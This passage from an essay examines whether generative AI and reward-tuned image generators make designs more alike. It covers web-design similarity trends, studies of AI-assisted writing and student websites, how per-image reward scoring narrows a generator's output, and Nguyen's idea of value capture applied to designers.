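The researchers' main explanations are shared code libraries, which supply ready-made page components, and the need to fit phone screens after the first iPhone appeared in 2007. Visual similarity rose along with the sharing of libraries (a correlation of 0.77), but any two things that increased over those years would correlate. Comparing pairs of sites gives better evidence, and it shows that the link varies by library. Two sites that both used Bootstrap, a library from Twitter, tended to have more similar layouts than other pairs, while two that both used jQuery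 Tools tended to have less similar ones.

A 44% fall over nine years is about 6% a year. If pages made in 2026 are more alike than those made in 2019, that earlier trend could explain it. To show that generators are responsible, researchers would need to compare designs made with them to designs people made without them, for similar clients and at about the same time.

### Better one by one, more alike together

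In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser compared short stories by writers who could get ideas from a language model with stories by writers who worked alone. The 600 people who evaluated the 293 stories rated those written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

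The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* explains that stories could become even more alike if writers learn that AI ideas earn them better ratings, because they would then have a reason to use AI more. Each writer would be acting sensibly, but none could restore the variety alone.

Later work on text mostly shows the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much to a collection's variety as essays by GPT-4. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a starker result from a task closer to design. In a reanalysis of an experiment where people invented toys, only 6% of the ChatGPT-generated ideas were unique, compared with all of the human ones, though the review presents this as the extreme case among several tasks.

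There is less evidence on finished visual designs. A team that included Reinecke, Wobbrock and Hiniker had 36 people design advertisements with and without generative AI, and both clients and online volunteers judged the AI-supported ones more creative and unconventional. This shows a gain for individual advertisements but leaves open whether AI made them more alike, because each could surprise a judge and still resemble the others.

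In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) analysed websites that 73 graduate students had made for 73 real businesses, from taco trucks to a veterinary clinic. The students described what they wanted in plain language, and a tool, usually Lovable, built the site. Their grades depended partly on avoiding "generic AI aesthetics", but the effective number of designs was 12. More than half of the sites used one of two serif typefaces for headings, and half used Inter for their main text. The most similar pair, for two unrelated IT consultancies, had a similarity of 0.86, compared with an average of 0.23.

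Boussioux and colleagues say that 73 design problems yielded roughly a dozen designs, but the formula doesn't support such a literal reading. It gives less than 73 for any 73 pages that have something in common, and the result hardly grows as pages are added. Ten times as many pages with the same spread of similarities would have an effective number of only about 14. They also compare the 12 with an effective number of 21.6 kinds of business, but that figure treats any two kinds as having nothing in common, so the businesses look more varied than they would under the same formula.

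The study also has no comparison group. The students had the same teacher and assignment, and some apparently pasted the assignment's wording into their requests. Small-business sites also have a lot in common however people make them. Boussioux and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to measure agency-designed and template-built sites the same way. So far, the study shows that the sites shared a good deal, but not that Lovable made them more alike than a template would have.

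How much working with AI reduces variety depends partly on what people are rewarded for and what the system shows them. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials of creative writing. People rewarded for being original relative to their peers produced more varied work as a group than people rewarded for quality alone. Those rewarded for originality still used the AI but copied less of its text. SciTechDaily's *New research challenges the myth that AI stifles human creativity* describes an experiment in which more than 800 people designed virtual cars with a system that showed them deliberately varied galleries, including some bad designs. The galleries encouraged people to explore more widely.

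### How much of the sameness comes from tuning

AI-assisted designs may look alike for several reasons. Generators learn from much the same pictures, developers tune them on similar votes, users make similar requests, and platforms add their own templates. An experiment that compares people who have a tuned model with people who have none measures the combined effect of all these factors.

There is a good theoretical reason to suspect tuning. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, show what happens when a reward model scores each image separately:

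rate of change of a look's share = its share × (its average score − the overall average score)

Suppose a generator makes photographs and woodcuts equally often, and photographs score 0.1 higher on average. After 10 units of training, photographs make up 73% of its output, and after 50 they make up more than 99%. This can happen even if raters don't dislike woodcuts, because each round of training builds on the one before, so a small advantage grows.

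This derivation leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting point. Separate scoring pulls designs towards one look, but a maker can limit this effect by giving the penalty more weight.

Liu and colleagues' remedy resembles Krea's diversity reward. It sorts the images made for one request into groups of similar images and gives a larger bonus to images in smaller groups. If 15 of 16 images are photographs and one is a woodcut, the woodcut's bonus is 4 and each photograph's is about 1. They also keep the generator closer to its pre-tuning behavior during the early steps of turning noise into an image, because the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety. Together, these changes raised variety by 13% to 18% at similar quality. But the baseline had no drift penalty, so a maker who already uses one can expect a smaller gain.

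The most direct way to isolate the effect of tuning is to measure one model before and after it. When Chen and colleagues did this with FLUX, the two tuning methods that reduced its range of styles and layouts also made faces more alike. The average similarity between faces rose from 0.28 to 0.35 with one method and to 0.39 with the other, even though the requests described people of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. The spread of brightness, contrast and colour strength fell by more than a third with one method and by more than half with the other.

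The size of the loss also depended on the reward. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its request, both methods left faces slightly more varied than before tuning, though the range of styles still shrank. Tuning can therefore greatly reduce variety, but the share of the sameness it causes is not fixed.

These figures also describe a model's output, while the worry is about the work of a profession. Designers can ask for unusual things and reject what looks familiar. Choi and colleagues found that feedback from simulated characters with varied life stories raised the average distance between images by 58% over images made without it. For interiors the increase was 180%, perhaps because the model otherwise kept producing modern minimalist rooms. Some of the sameness evidently comes from everyone asking in the same way, though images that strayed from the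 brief would also have raised the measured distance.

A better experiment would give the same briefs to three groups of designers, one with no generator, one with an untuned model and one with the tuned version of that model. Suppose the effective number of posters was 20, 14 and 11, respectively. The untuned generator would account for six of the nine lost, and tuning for the other three. This study is feasible because makers such as Krea have released early versions of their models, but none of these experiments made this comparison.

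### When the number becomes the aim

The other harm happens inside one designer's head, and counting designs can't detect it. C. Thi Nguyen describes it in *Value Capture* (2024). Someone buys a fitness tracker to get healthier, for example, and ends up caring about her step count. Applied to a designer, the argument runs:

1. Her values are rich and subtle, and she can't fully put them into words.
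2. Her workplace offers a simplified version of them, usually a number.
3. The number comes to dominate her reasoning about what to make.
4. A number that has to work for many people leaves out what is particular to her and her projects.
5. She is better off with values that she can adjust to her own circumstances.
6. So once the number dominates, she has handed over a task that she had good reason to keep.

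Designers at the Japanese company had to beat AdScoreAI's benchmark, but it is unclear whether that simplified number came to dominate their reasoning. A designer who keeps adjusting a draft because the company requires a win has lost some control, but she may still value what she did before. Most of them complained about such adjustments, which suggests that they still had another standard. The designer who said "I don't trust my sensitivity" sounds closer to having adopted the score as a standard, though this could also be modesty about predicting clicks. Taking the score away for a month would help to tell the difference, because designers who had only been complying would go back to their own judgement, while those whose values had changed would miss the number.

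Chasing a score can also be harmless. Nguyen has argued elsewhere that game players take on artificial goals wholeheartedly and drop them when the game ends. The AdScoreAI user who stopped chasing ever higher scores was likewise still able to drop the goal.

A defender of scores will dispute the fifth premise, because a designer's own values may serve her badly when the audience is nothing like her. A woman in her twenties designing an advertisement for men in their sixties probably does better with the score than without it. This supports using the score as evidence about those men, but she can still decide that the advertisement should be honest, legible and a little funny, none of which the score was built to measure. Her values are captured only if she stops asking whether the advertisement has those qualities.

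Nguyen also accepts that simple numbers are useful. Because they leave out context, people who have never met can use them to compare their work. A company with hundreds of advertisements a week may reasonably want to compare its designs this way. It could get much of the benefit by recording scores without making them targets for designers.

### Whether looking changes liking

Most tuned generators never show their users a score, so value capture in Nguyen's sense doesn't quite describe what happens to those users. Designers instead see the crowd's standard in the finished pictures. Guo and colleagues suspect that designers gradually come to accept the pictures' polish as the mark of good work, which would happen only if seeing such pictures changes what designers like.

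Two experiments tested whether people like paintings more after seeing them repeatedly, and got different results. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure* (2003), the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed students lesser-known Impressionist paintings during a course on another subject. Students who hadn't seen them tended to prefer the famous paintings, but by the end of the course his students no longer did. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Aaron Meskin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Thomas Kinkade's sentimental cottage scenes. The more often students had seen one, the less they liked it, which didn't happen with paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais.

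If glossy generated posters are more like Kinkade's cottages, a designer who sees hundreds a week should grow tired of them. Product design research cited by Boussioux and colleagues also suggests this, finding that people prefer typical designs at first sight but that atypical ones gain the advantage with repeated viewing. Neither painting experiment used generated images or professional designers, so the results only hint at how designers would react. They do show that seeing something more often doesn't reliably make people like it more.

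*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which people's work remained more alike even after they lost access to AI help. This could mean that their standards had changed, but they might equally have remembered the AI's ideas or kept a habit they had picked up.

The website builders seem to have suffered the first harm without the second. In 48 of 78 written reflections, students discussed originality or the generic look of AI work, and many described trying to avoid that look. They rated the quality of their sites at 6.1 out of 7 on average, but neither that rating nor how much they felt in charge was detectably related to how distinctive a site was. The students still wanted to be different, but they had no way to see the other 72 sites, so they couldn't tell whether they had succeeded.

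Researchers could test whether a generator changes designers' standards by having designers rank the same human-made posters before they start using it and again six months later. If their rankings move towards the reward model's scores, and the rankings of designers using an untuned version don't, tuning has probably changed what the first group likes. Designers' requests alone would be weaker evidence, because a designer may stop asking for woodcuts only because she has given up on getting a good one.

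### Conventions, fashions and newcomers

Some sameness is useful. Goree and colleagues note that designers may have tested common patterns thoroughly, that visitors already know how to use them, and that popular libraries often include code for accessibility. This argument is much stronger for a checkout page, where an original design can stop a customer from completing an order, than for a theatre poster. It may also partly explain why Boussioux and colleagues found that the tops of the students' pages, where a business introduces itself, were markedly less alike than the pages as a whole. Lower down, a familiar arrangement of services, prices and opening hours probably helps visitors. But Goree and colleagues also point out that accessible sites don't have to look alike.

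A second reply is that designers have always copied one another and fashions have always spread. That is true, and fashions also end. Web pages grew more varied before they grew more alike, and a deliberately raw style called web brutalism appeared as a reaction to the sameness. But designers can only react to sameness they notice. The theatre's designer can see rival posters at the bus stop and decide to do something else. A student building one website saw only her own, and the people she showed it to didn't help her notice. In 65 documented feedback sessions, owners asked for correct opening hours, customers asked for easier navigation, and nobody asked for a site that looked less like other sites, although Jo and Raghavan's trials suggest that rewarding originality can work.

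AI might also add variety by letting more people design. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports experiments in which designers with little expertise did more creative work with AI, both when finding ideas and when carrying them out. Experts gained only when finding ideas. In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu compared artists on an online platform who had adopted AI with similar artists who had not. A small group of adopters produced a larger number of novel works in total because they made so much more, although a smaller proportion of their work was novel.

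Whether that is a gain depends on who is looking. Suppose a town's designers used to make 100 posters a year, ten of them unlike anything before. With generators, the town gets 1,000 posters, of which 30 are new. A designer looking for inspiration can now find three times as many new posters, but for someone waiting for a bus, the share that are new has fallen from one in ten to about one in 33. Many of the extra posters, though, should be compared with the template or handwritten notice a café would otherwise have used, which may have been no more original.

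Boussioux and colleagues suggest that platforms tell users how common their designs are, for instance that people generated 4,000 similar layouts that week. This would give the student the information she lacked, and she could ignore it where a familiar layout serves visitors better. But it would also give her another simple number to follow. If she scrambled a clear menu to make her site look rarer, her page would be more distinctive, but she would be designing to a new borrowed standard.
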